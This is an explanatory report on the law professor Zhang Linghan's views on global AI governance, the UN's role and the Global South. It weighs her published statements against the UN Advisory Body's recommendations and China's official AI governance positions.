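# Zhang Linghan on global AI governance and the Global South

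## Who is Zhang Linghan, and what is the record of her views?

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who works on the regulation of algorithms and artificial intelligence. In October 2023 she became one of two Chinese members of an expert group advising the United Nations on how states should govern AI together. Most of her work concerns Chinese domestic law. She has spoken less often, and more briefly, about global AI governance (the rules, institutions and agreements between states on developing and using AI) and what say developing countries should have in it.

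Zhang gave her fullest interview on global AI governance and the Global South in November 2023, when the UN had no forum like its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, where governments, companies, academics and civil society discussed the widening technological gap between the AI superpowers and other countries. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

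### Career and posts

In September 2024 TIME magazine put Zhang on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Its one-paragraph profile, *Zhang Linghan* (2024), introduces her as the first-listed author of a draft AI law for China. A group of scholars proposed the draft as a single comprehensive statute on AI, and it has no legal force. TIME describes China as having circulated the draft, so a reader could mistake it for a government bill.

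China has so far regulated AI through a series of narrow measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services, the labelling of AI-made content and, in 2026, chatbots that imitate human companions. Zhang (2026) discussed each measure in *Progressive AI regulation*, an article for the newspaper China Daily, and still treated a comprehensive AI law as a future step.

Zhang also sits on technology-related expert committees at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology industry, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. TIME adds that she has taken part in consultations on laws and regulations about algorithms, data protection and platforms, and credits much of China's progress in regulating AI to her influence. That credit is a journalist's judgement, and the profile does not trace any particular provision to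 her. The committee seats are firmer evidence of her influence. They do not make her a government official, but they place her closer to the ministries than most academics, which is relevant when she speaks on matters where Beijing has a position.

In *巴黎AI峰会与会中国专家接受《环球时报》专访*, a February 2025 interview for the Chinese-language edition of the Global Times, Liu Yang introduced Zhang as a professor at the university's institute for data law. By April 2026, China Daily described her as director of the university's Institute for AI Law and Governance.

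### The UN Advisory Body

The expert group was the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence ("the Advisory Body"). The UN first suggested the idea in 2020, in the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, and António Guterres launched the body in October 2023. He later explained why in a video message, the UN's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. Generative AI had surged in popularity, and there were serious concerns that a few countries and companies held most of the power over it. He wanted advice on how to share the benefits of AI while dealing with its risks.

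The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries. There were more than 2,000 nominations, according to a UN press release. Zhang said in Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023) that 19 of the members were men and 20 were women. The other Chinese member was Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Its task was to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements, but it had no power to make rules. The members published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one, with seven recommendations, in September 2024. According to the OECD's entry *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), their consultation between the two reports included 18 discussions on particular topics, more than 250 written submissions and over 50 meetings and events,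 with more than 2,000 participants in all.

The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), states two rules on its first page that limit how much of this work can be attributed to Zhang. Members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers. The report also records a majority consensus, so members declared only broad agreement with its findings and recommendations and did not have to endorse every point.

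The Global Times reported in its interview that Zhang felt "incredibly honored to represent China" on the body, but under the rule on personal capacity she formally did not represent it. The phrase is the reporter's, and she may have meant only that she was one of two Chinese people in the group. Still, the wording suggests that either she or the newspaper saw the seat as partly a national one. Attribution has to follow the formal rule, under which nothing Zhang said as a member was a statement by the Chinese government or the UN.

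The Advisory Body almost certainly no longer sits. *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members throughout, described the body's report as the conclusion of a yearlong process. The OECD entry also states that the body has concluded, but dates this to October 2026, which must be a mistake because the OECD last updated the page in July 2025. October 2024 would fit the other evidence. China Daily still called Zhang a member in April 2026, when "former member" would have been more accurate.

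A reader who sees that description today could also confuse the Advisory Body with the newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. The United Nations Information Center in Washington calls the panel the direct product of an Advisory Body recommendation, but it is a separate institution with a separate membership.

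### Terms used in the debate

The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific as a political group. Zhang Naigen (2025), in *"全球南方"与国际法*, an article on the Global South and international law, observes that treaties and UN resolutions use "the South" for developing countries, as the counterpart of a developed "North", but that the wider term "Global South" has not yet entered the UN's normative documents. Membership therefore depends partly on political claims. This matters for China, which describes itself as a developing country and is also one of the two countries where AI capabilities are most concentrated.

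The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and the ability to build, use and regulate AI. The gap is starkest in computing power. The UN AI Advisory Body reported in 2024 that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models. In *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025), a report on ways to pay for closing the gap, the UN Secretary-General wrote that countries without the means to design, build and deploy AI risk becoming mere consumers of technology designed by others, or suppliers of resources for it.

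Capacity building is the usual proposed remedy. It covers training, funding, infrastructure and institutional help that let a country build, use and regulate AI itself. It does not require every country to train its own large model. The Advisory Body held that every society, whether it buys, borrows or builds AI, needs at least enough knowledge to understand what the technology can and cannot do, use it suitably and handle local risks.

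Multilateralism is decision-making among many states under common rules. In this debate it mainly means working through the United Nations, where every member state has a seat in the General Assembly, rather than through meetings whose hosts choose whom to invite. Before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, for example, people argued over whether it would invite China. It did, and a Chinese vice-minister spoke at the opening session.

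Fragmentation is the growth of national or bloc rules that differ, conflict or shut others out. Some of it begins with vocabulary. The Advisory Body found that the main standards organisations had not agreed on definitions even for "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". It was more worried that the world would split into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes". A company selling one AI system in several countries would then face different demands in each, and a country with little regulatory capacity would have to work out which bloc's rules to follow.

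### Her known statements, by date

Zhang's public record on these questions is short. Six statements make it up, and some of them only touch on international governance.

- 9 November 2023: an interview with the English-language Global Times, on the British summit, the UN and China's part in global AI governance.
- June 2024: a remark on the role of the UN at a seminar in Beijing. TIME quoted one sentence of it and linked to the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank.
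- 5 July 2024: a talk and a panel discussion at a forum on AI safety in Shanghai, mainly on how China regulates AI. The organiser, Concordia AI (2024), published a summary.
- August 2024: a video interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, which CGTN (2024) introduced as a conversation about China's approach to regulation, in the week that the EU's AI Act came into force.
- 12 February 2025: the interview with Liu Yang in the Chinese-language Global Times, after she had attended the AI summit in Paris, on how foreign experts now regard Chinese AI.
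- 28 April 2026: the signed article in China Daily, on China's step-by-step regulation of AI and its possible use as a reference point for other countries.

Her most direct remarks about the UN thus date from 2023 and 2024, before the Advisory Body delivered its final report and well before the new scientific panel or the Geneva dialogue. They are evidence of her views at that time. The 2026 article is the most recent text, but it is about Chinese regulation and contains little about intergovernmental institutions.

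### How much weight each source bears

The China Daily article is the best evidence of Zhang's views because it is the only text in the record that she signed. She is therefore responsible for all of it, including the order of the argument and the emphasis. China Daily is a state-owned newspaper that writes for foreign readers, and Zhang contributed the piece to its in-house think tank, China Watch. The article shows what she was willing to argue in public under her own name, but it is a poor guide to any reservations she may have, since scholars don't normally air them in articles of this kind.

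Direct quotations come next: they are her words, or a translation of them, but selected by someone else. The sentence TIME quotes from the Beijing seminar is clear enough on its own, but the profile doesn't show what she said before it or whether she later qualified it. The Global Times quotations are longer and include more of her reasoning.

Much of the record is paraphrase, which needs more care. The Global Times interview mixes quotations, sentences ending in "Zhang said" and sentences with no attribution. One unattributed passage explains that countries have not reached a consensus because they differ in their development of AI and in their experience of governing its risks. This may be her view or background added by the reporter. Other sentences report her as saying that China supports a particular position. Taken literally, these describe government policy, which she could describe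 accurately without agreeing with it.

The Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group and had little reason to print a Chinese expert's disagreement with Chinese policy. A paraphrase there that matches the official position is therefore weak evidence of how far Zhang herself agrees with it. A departure from the official line would be much stronger evidence of her views, because neither she nor the newspaper would have made it casually.

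Concordia AI's summary of the Shanghai forum is also paraphrase. Concordia AI works on AI safety and was reporting on its own event, which had speakers from several countries. The summary's weakness is that it reduced Zhang's talk to four sentences and her part in the panel discussion to two, but Concordia AI put recordings of the speeches online, so readers can check the summary against them. TIME's paraphrases are harder to check. Its profile describes her as outspoken on regulating military AI and on giving every nation a say in global standards, but quotes nothing from her on military AI.

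The Advisory Body's final report is weak evidence of Zhang's own views. She was one of 39 members, they agreed by majority, and the report does not record who argued for what. Readers can reasonably infer that she could accept its general direction, but they should not attribute a specific recommendation to her unless she has said something similar elsewhere. The Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's October 2023 statement of principles, is even weaker evidence of her views. Zhang discussed it with the Global Times as a commentator.

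## Why does she want the United Nations at the centre?

Zhang made most of her case for the UN in the November 2023 interview with the Global Times. She did not set it out as a single argument, but four of her remarks fit together as one:

1. The risks of AI could spread across borders whether states cooperate or confront each other.
2. The world has no unified rules for AI, and no international organisation coordinates its governance.
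3. States widely recognise the UN's central position in global governance.
4. Mechanisms built within the UN are therefore the most likely to win consensus.

The reporter quoted Zhang directly on the missing rules and the UN's standing, and paraphrased her points about borders and consensus. The quotes come from a passage where she called this "the opportune moment" to start governing AI internationally. The "therefore" is a reconstruction, because she made the remark about consensus elsewhere in the interview, while discussing an international regulator.

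Seven months later, she put the claim more bluntly at the Beijing seminar in June 2024, saying, "The U.N. should be the most important international organization in global AI governance," according to TIME. Her wording doesn't exclude other forums, and she had already welcomed the British summit as an important step. Zeng Yi, the other Chinese member of the Advisory Body, was more explicit about the division of labour in CGTN's *Expert* (2025). He argued that no single platform can solve every problem, that groups such as the G20 and BRICS deal with their own challenges, and that only the UN can tie the efforts together. Zeng was speaking for himself, though Zhang may well agree.

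Zhang supported the UN without backing any particular regulator. The Global Times brought up a Financial Times report that some Chinese AI scientists had joined Western scholars in calling for an international regulatory body, with compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems. Zhang replied that it was "still too early" to discuss what kind of body states could build, since they were still negotiating. She neither rejected a regulator nor endorsed the scientists' proposals. She described the Advisory Body as a source of suggestions for a possible future institution, and expected the results at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, likewise thought that the group could shape a future UN agency.

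### Her reading of the Bletchley Declaration

The interview appeared a week after the British summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint declaration. Zhang thought the declaration outlined a global governance mechanism, and said it proposed four specific mechanisms for safety cooperation, research, supervision and education. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) supports only part of her account.

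| Mechanism Zhang described | Closest passage in the Declaration |
|---|---|
| Safety cooperation | A promise to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on the most advanced AI, through existing forums and further summits. No new body. |
| Safety research network | Support for an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". |
| Safety supervision | Countries build their own risk-based policies, and the signatories encourage developers to be transparent. No international supervision. |
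| Safety education | No education scheme. The signatories welcome policies that could help developing countries with capacity building. |

If Zhang spoke in Chinese, translation may explain some of the difference. The usual Chinese word for "mechanism" (机制) can refer to almost any regular arrangement, so "cooperation mechanism" is a fair description in that sense. "Supervision" is harder to explain this way. The nearest thing to it at Bletchley was a separate statement on testing AI systems for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not include China among the participants, which it lists as ten countries, the EU and ten company names, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

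Zhang also told the newspaper that the Declaration mirrored principles in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, naming a human-centric approach, fairness and non-discrimination, and sovereign equality. The Declaration calls for human-centric AI, fairness and the reduction of bias, but does not mention sovereign equality. The signatories accepted only that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws.

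The Declaration is weak evidence for putting the UN at the centre. Its signatories shared Zhang's premise that many AI risks are international by nature, but they chose to rely on existing forums and more summits. They mentioned the UN only once, in a reference to its Sustainable Development Goals.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

The Advisory Body had to turn the general case for the UN into institutions. In September 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

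1. an international scientific panel on AI;
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance;
3. an AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and find the gaps;
4. a capacity development network;
5. a global fund for AI;
6. a global AI data framework, with common principles for the data that developers use to train AI;
7. an AI office within the UN Secretariat.

The members modelled the scientific panel partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments and leaves policy to them. Volunteer experts from many disciplines would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties, and identify where scientists agree and where they need more research. They would also write quarterly digests on uses of AI for development and extra reports when new risks emerged.

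The policy dialogue would bring together governments, companies and civil society twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would compare their national approaches and discuss the panel's reports. They could also choose to tell each other about serious AI incidents that had strained or overwhelmed their own agencies.

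The office's small staff, some of them on loan from UN agencies, would report to the Secretary-General, advise him on AI, support the new bodies and coordinate the many parts of the UN that already work on the subject. The office would have no power over states or companies.

None of the seven is a regulator. The members said large international institutions are difficult to build and proposed a light network instead. They added that if the risks became more acute, AI might one day need bodies with more authority that could monitor, verify and enforce. This is close to Zhang's view ten months earlier that it was "too early", though she may not have influenced them.

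### What states created

Governments acted first on the panel and the dialogue, committing to both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. Eleven months later, the UN General Assembly settled the details in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. No state called for one, though a government can accept a text this way without liking every part of it.

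No more than two members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may come from any one country or employer. The panel has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so the experts can describe dangers but cannot tell governments which rules to adopt.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for at most two days, half as often as the Advisory Body wanted. Its two co-chairs write a summary, so governments don't have to negotiate a joint text. The Assembly left the sharing of AI incidents off the Dialogue's list of topics. Its resolution also created no AI office and asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources.

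Military AI is outside their remit. TIME reports that Zhang wants it regulated, but not what rules she has in mind or where states should negotiate them. The Advisory Body also wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses, and named the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs as the part of the system to involve on military ones. Yang, in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, reported a lecture in Beijing by Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute. Geiss urged governments and industry to turn to pragmatic dialogue, with a major global convention unlikely in the short term. Even if the UN became the main forum for civilian AI, as Zhang hopes, that alone would do little to regulate military AI.

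More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The Panel presented a report that its members had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the members warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

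### Does universal membership produce agreement?

Zhang starts from the well-supported claim that no single nation can manage AI's potential harms alone. The governments at Bletchley took this view, as did Carme Artigas, co-chair of the Advisory Body, in GZERO Media (2024). But this is only a reason for states to cooperate, which they could do outside the UN.

She was also right in 2023 that nobody was coordinating the rules. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven rich countries were parties to all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none. The Panel and the Dialogue have since given the excluded countries a place to meet, although neither body can make rules.

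Much more of her case depends on her claim about consensus, for which the evidence is mixed. In August 2025 states agreed to set up two bodies and on how to run them, but in Geneva they were much further apart on substance. A post on EJIL: Talk! compared the delegations' statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Delegates often asked for some coordination of rules, but said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. The post did identify access to the technology and the ability to govern it as a recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

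In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected. Russia drafted the text in support of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency that covered the vote. Some governments may have been voting against the sponsor or particular wording rather than the UN's role. Still, 104 states voted against the draft or abstained, only 15 months after the Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote. It is harder now than in 2023 to say that states widely recognise the UN's central position, at least on AI.

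Zhang gave the lack of unified rules as a reason to act, but she also told the Global Times that the best choice was cooperation "within the scope of consensus". These two positions are in tension. Each additional government makes an agreement more representative but also brings more objections, so the area of consensus tends to shrink. Among 193 states, it may include little more than meetings, research and technical help. These are useful, and some countries have never had them, but they fall far short of unified rules.

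### Can the UN act when the leading AI states disagree?

A majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution over American objections, and the Panel can publish findings that the American or Chinese government dislikes. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations and cannot oblige either government to restrain its developers.

Senior UN officials acknowledge that global agreement on AI is hard to reach. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported from the AI for Good summit in Geneva that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Chinese scholars who favour a UN-centred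 system also acknowledge its difficulties. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University has published the abstract of a 2026 paper that describes the UN as the actor with the greatest potential to be a central platform, but notes constraints both inside and outside the organisation.

Technical standards may offer a way round the deadlock. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau, told the same summit that they were the most practical starting point for cooperation. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to turn such work into a testing system. This would be a form of UN leadership, with less publicity and no treaty. It would also give considerable influence to the countries that send the most engineers. China is currently better organised for this than its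 rivals, as one Western executive complained on stage.

### The UN or smaller groups?

Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, makes the best case for the UN. He formerly negotiated on AI there for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He argues that many of them value the UN for its legitimacy, because it is the only platform where every country can help shape global governance. Countries that adopt technology and rules designed elsewhere may become dependent on them, and unfair arrangements are hard to correct later. His example is international tax. Developing countries regard the division of taxing rights negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as unfair, so they are now pursuing a UN convention. Using the UN for AI from the start could avoid the same problem.

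One argument for smaller groups is that advanced AI is concentrated in a few countries, so a handful of governments can reach most of the leading developers and have fewer positions to reconcile. The 2024 Seoul summit led to a commitment to link AI safety institutes across ten countries and the EU. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley declaration, which shows that a summit can include the main rivals without including every country. The summits have been weaker on continuity. Oweke observes that the 2025 Paris summit moved from safety towards investment and that India's 2026 summit concentrated on the Global South. He finds that the series has struggled to turn promises into lasting, coordinated results.

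The case for small groups and the case for the UN are compatible. Small groups are better placed to test dangerous systems, which requires access to companies and expertise that few governments have. The UN has the stronger case on questions where poorer countries' consent and participation matter most, such as access to AI and common definitions. Zhang's argument works well for those questions but less well for testing. Danil Kerimi, a senior consultant to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, expects both approaches to continue. In an interview with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, he predicted targeted agreements that benefit small and medium-sized countries, alongside long-term dialogue at the UN.

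Governments will have a chance to strengthen the UN track when they review the Global Digital Compact. Oweke expects that review between October 2027 and August 2028. Before then, the co-chairs of the New York Dialogue must consult governments and seek common ground on priorities for AI governance. At the review, states could give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome or open talks on a legal instrument. They could also decide that the two bodies have been ineffective and close them.

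## What does she say about developing countries, and how close is she to China's official position?

Zhang has said very little about developing countries. TIME reported in 2024 that she wanted every country, "no matter what size", to have a voice in global AI standards. This is TIME's paraphrase, and it refers to size rather than wealth, so it covers Singapore as much as Malawi. The other relevant remark, "China supports the development of technology for the benefit of people worldwide", comes from her 2023 interview with the Global Times. The newspaper quoted it without naming the speaker, but the words are almost certainly hers. The remark addresses who should benefit from technology but not who should build or regulate it.

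She does not mention developing countries in that interview, and she has no known public statement on training, computing power or funding for them. She may have discussed these subjects at the Beijing seminar in June 2024, from which TIME quoted one sentence.

One of her technical points matters for the Global South, although she made it about Chinese. She told the Global Times that models such as ChatGPT and Claude operate in English and translate for users of other languages, which can distort the meaning. She said the problem needs more attention the more a language differs from English. Her explanation is imprecise, since developers train these models on text in many languages and the models need no separate translation step. But the concern is sound, especially for languages with little written material online. The UN Secretary-General wrote in his July 2025 financing report that many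 countries struggle to collect and maintain data in such languages. Zhang's reasoning would support funding that work, but she did not propose it.

### The capacity network and the global fund

The Advisory Body was much more specific. According to a United Nations speech a week after the final report, its capacity development network would connect AI centres and provide expertise and training data, especially for developing countries. Its global fund would help every country reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. The members considered existing funds too small and their mandates too narrow. They also wanted companies and public bodies to contribute in kind, partly through the network. The members made these proposals collectively, and there is no record of what Zhang thought of the network or the fund.

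The Secretary-General's financing report was about how to pay for them. He sorted countries into five levels, from level 0, with unreliable connections and hardly any expertise, to level 4, where developers build large models of their own. Countries at levels 0 and 1 can rarely attract private investors or loans, because the expected returns are too low. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries also had no national AI strategy.

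He put the fund's initial size at $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to start moving a group of countries from level 0 to level 1 within two to four years. All contributions would be voluntary. Besides ordinary donations, he suggested that large technology platforms give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Creditors could also cancel debt in return for investment in AI capacity. He did not think funds announced elsewhere would fill the gap. A planned African fund was worth $60 billion, but 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might get nothing from the recent announcements, and some of those had no clear source of money.

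A year later, in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was still asking for the "proposed" fund to be set up.

The network has made more progress. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University is a founding member of the UN-supported Global AI Capacity Development Network, and its *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) describes a meeting of member institutions in Shanghai. António Guterres announced the same month that more than 20 countries, including China, would contribute to a UN-supported capacity-building network, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). He used a slightly different name but appears to mean the same one.

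A network is easier to start than a fund because universities can join with their existing staff. But exchanging expertise will not pay for data centres, and at the Shanghai meeting the Cambodian researcher Chuor Porchourng named a shortage of infrastructure as one of the main bottlenecks.

### Comparison with the Initiative

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, the same month Zhang joined the Advisory Body. China submitted the same text to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, so it remains current policy. The table compares six of the initiative's points with her known statements.

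| China's position in the Initiative | Zhang's known position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sovereignty:** countries that supply AI must respect other states' sovereignty and obey their laws. | Named "sovereign equality" as one of the Initiative's principles (2023, paraphrase). | Matching |
| **Right to develop:** all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". | No known statement. | Not addressed |
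| **Exclusive groups:** states should not form them to obstruct other countries' AI development. | No known statement on such groups. | Not addressed |
| **Voice:** developing countries need more representation in global AI governance. | Every nation should have a say in standards (2024, paraphrase). | Matching, though she does not single out developing countries |
| **Assistance:** states should help developing countries close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. | No known statement. | Not addressed |
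| **United Nations:** states should discuss, within the UN framework, setting up an institution to govern AI. | The UN should be the most important organisation, but it was "still too early" to discuss the kind of regulator (2023–24). | Matching on the UN, differing slightly on a new institution |

The one difference is that Zhang was more cautious than her government had been a few weeks earlier. The difference is small, because she was answering a question about a regulator with real powers, while China had proposed only discussions about an institution whose powers it did not specify.

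"Sovereign equality" is the UN Charter principle that all states have the same legal standing. The phrase does not appear in the Initiative's English text, where China writes separately about respecting sovereignty and about equal rights. Zhang or her translator may have combined the two. The principle fits her view that size should not decide who has a say.

Zhang's position on military AI is probably compatible with Chinese policy. According to TIME, she wants military AI regulated. In the Initiative, China asks countries only for a "prudent and responsible attitude", but Chinese diplomats have also called in UN speeches for safeguards against the military misuse of AI.

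### A say in the rules and a right to develop AI

TIME and China's Initiative make different points in very similar words. TIME used "no matter what size" to describe a say in setting standards, while the Initiative used "regardless of their size" to assert a right to develop and use the technology.

A government with a say in AI rules can propose them, object to them and perhaps vote on them. A right to develop AI would protect a country from others that try to hold it back, for instance through export controls on chips. A Pacific island state could help write a safety standard without ever training a model, while a country with successful AI companies might have to follow standards it had no part in writing.

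China wants developing countries to have both a say in the rules for AI and the right to develop it. The right to develop AI serves China's own interests more directly because China is a target of American chip controls, but Chinese officials also present it as a cause shared by the whole Global South. Minlu Zhang (2025) reports in *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, promised in May 2025 to "respect and protect the rights of developing countries to develop and utilize AI". Zhang Linghan may well agree with Fu, but in her known remarks she supports only a say in the rules.

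### How independent is she?

Zhang formally served on the Advisory Body in a personal capacity, but the Global Times linked her seat to China's national role. A Fudan University text also mentions Chinese experts' work on the body in arguing that China acts as a "rule developer".

Her own language is sometimes close to the government's. At the Shanghai forum in July 2024, according to Concordia AI, she emphasised China's commitment to a "community of shared future for humankind", a standard slogan of Chinese foreign policy that also appears, in a slightly different version, at the start of the Initiative. She also said China's future AI law should be a "calling card" for explaining its model of governance to the rest of the world. Because she hopes the law will be admired abroad, she is not a neutral judge of that model, though lawyers in Brussels or Washington often have similar hopes for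 their own laws.

Zhang's description of China as a "follower" in AI is less independent than it sounds. In 2023 she used it to explain why people in China expressed less concern than Westerners about the risks of advanced AI. By the Shanghai forum, she was calling China a "leading follower". Other Chinese experts were saying much the same. In a 2024 opinion article on the Chinese-language Global Times website, Xiao Qian wrote that China and other developing countries were still following in core AI capabilities because they lacked computing power, data, talent and investment. That argument helps Beijing because it places China among the countries that need to catch up.

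Zeng Yi, the other Chinese member of the Advisory Body, supported China's action plan for capacity building in an opinion article for the Global Times. He also called for a central UN office for AI at the Shanghai forum, two months before the Advisory Body recommended one. Zhang has made no known comment on the action plan, more likely because she mostly works on domestic law than because she has reservations about it.

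On the available evidence, she holds a narrower version of the official position. She has endorsed its general principles but left out most of its specific demands. A Chinese law professor could reach these views independently, so they do not show that she takes instructions from the government. But she has not publicly disagreed with Beijing on any major point about global AI governance, so outsiders can learn little about the position's merits from her support.

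### What China has done since 2023

China turned part of the Initiative into a General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. The Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024, with 143 states co-sponsoring, according to the research site Lingua Sinica. The resolution encourages states to help developing countries build their AI capacity and gain more say in governance, but does not oblige anyone to pay for this.

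Two months later, foreign minister Wang Yi announced a ten-point action plan on capacity building, covering digital infrastructure, model development, skills, data and safety. By then, China and the UN Secretariat had held a first workshop in Shanghai with representatives of nearly 40 countries. China and Zambia also chair a group of UN members that meets on the subject. In May 2025, Fu Cong presented the resolution and the plan as successors to the Initiative, as China Daily (2025) reported.

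The most ambitious step is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to Fu Bo's China Economic Net article *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026). In the same week, China promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, announced cooperation centres with regional groups including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and said it would deploy its AI weather-warning system in 30 countries.

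The training offer is small for the number of countries it is meant to serve. If China divided the places equally among the 134 countries in the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year. That could still make a real difference to a small regulator with a handful of technical staff.

### Does WAICO support the UN or compete with it?

Chinese officials say WAICO will support the UN. In September 2025, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu called WAICO a response to the Global South and looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between it and the UN's Global Dialogue, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chatham House, however, concluded in an August 2026 commentary that the UN process cannot compete with WAICO or with Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains. It suggested that the UN would do better to help other countries make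 their rules and tests compatible.

WAICO also does not fully match the Initiative. In 2023 China wanted states to discuss a new institution within the UN framework. It then founded one through a separate agreement that only 29 countries signed, so most of the UN's 193 members are outside it.

WAICO would strengthen the UN system if it trained officials, paid for computing power and linked its centres to the UN-supported network, particularly while the global fund does not exist. But it would compete with the UN if it wrote its own standards and made access to Chinese technology depend on them. In either case, the two will probably compete for some attention, because small governments have few AI specialists to send to meetings.

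Zhang has made no known public statement about WAICO. In 2024 she said the UN should be the most important organisation, which would rank WAICO below it, but that was a year before China proposed WAICO and she may have changed her mind. Zeng Yi described to CGTN a division of labour that would leave room for WAICO, though he was talking about international bodies in general.

### Is a seat at the table enough?

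The main challenge to Zhang's emphasis on having a say is that a government may attend every meeting and still be unable to tell whether the AI system it is buying works. Some of the clearest advocates of this view are Chinese. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University argue that inclusion depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision". They write that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is easy, but real inclusion means that these countries can evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and get access to computing power.

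They cite a count of about 4,438 data centres in the United States and 260 in all of Africa. The count is crude, since it also shows China with fewer data centres than Germany, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South can act as one bloc. India, Brazil and the Gulf states are capable enough to propose their own rules. Most African Union members put development first, ASEAN balances outside rules against one another, and small island states rely heavily on templates from international organisations. Brazil can use a vote on standards immediately, while Fiji may first need someone who can assess the draft. Cai and Guan therefore expect countries to cooperate on particular problems, such as affordable computing power or data in local languages. They recommend multilateral finance and contracts that do not lock a country into one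 supplier.

The South Centre agrees that access to AI without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". The gaps it wants closed include energy, computing power, finance, skills and institutions able to test AI systems. But it also demands an equal voice for the Global South and wants the discussions to remain centred on the UN. On this view, Zhang is right that inclusion requires capability, but her public remarks leave out the equal voice and the UN's central role.

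Having a say in AI governance can help countries gain AI capability. Developing countries used the General Assembly to put capacity building on the agenda, and a UN-supported network now exists. But votes did not persuade wealthy countries and companies to pay into the global fund. A year after the Assembly received the Secretary-General's financing options, the money had not appeared, even though every member state has a seat there.

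Some governments are trying to build AI capability together without waiting for a global fund. Chatham House points to Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African initiative that develops models in African languages and charges for services in local currencies. Such projects could also give these countries more influence when they negotiate. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a researcher at a Senegalese university, told the Shanghai meeting that strengthening developing countries' negotiating ability should come first.

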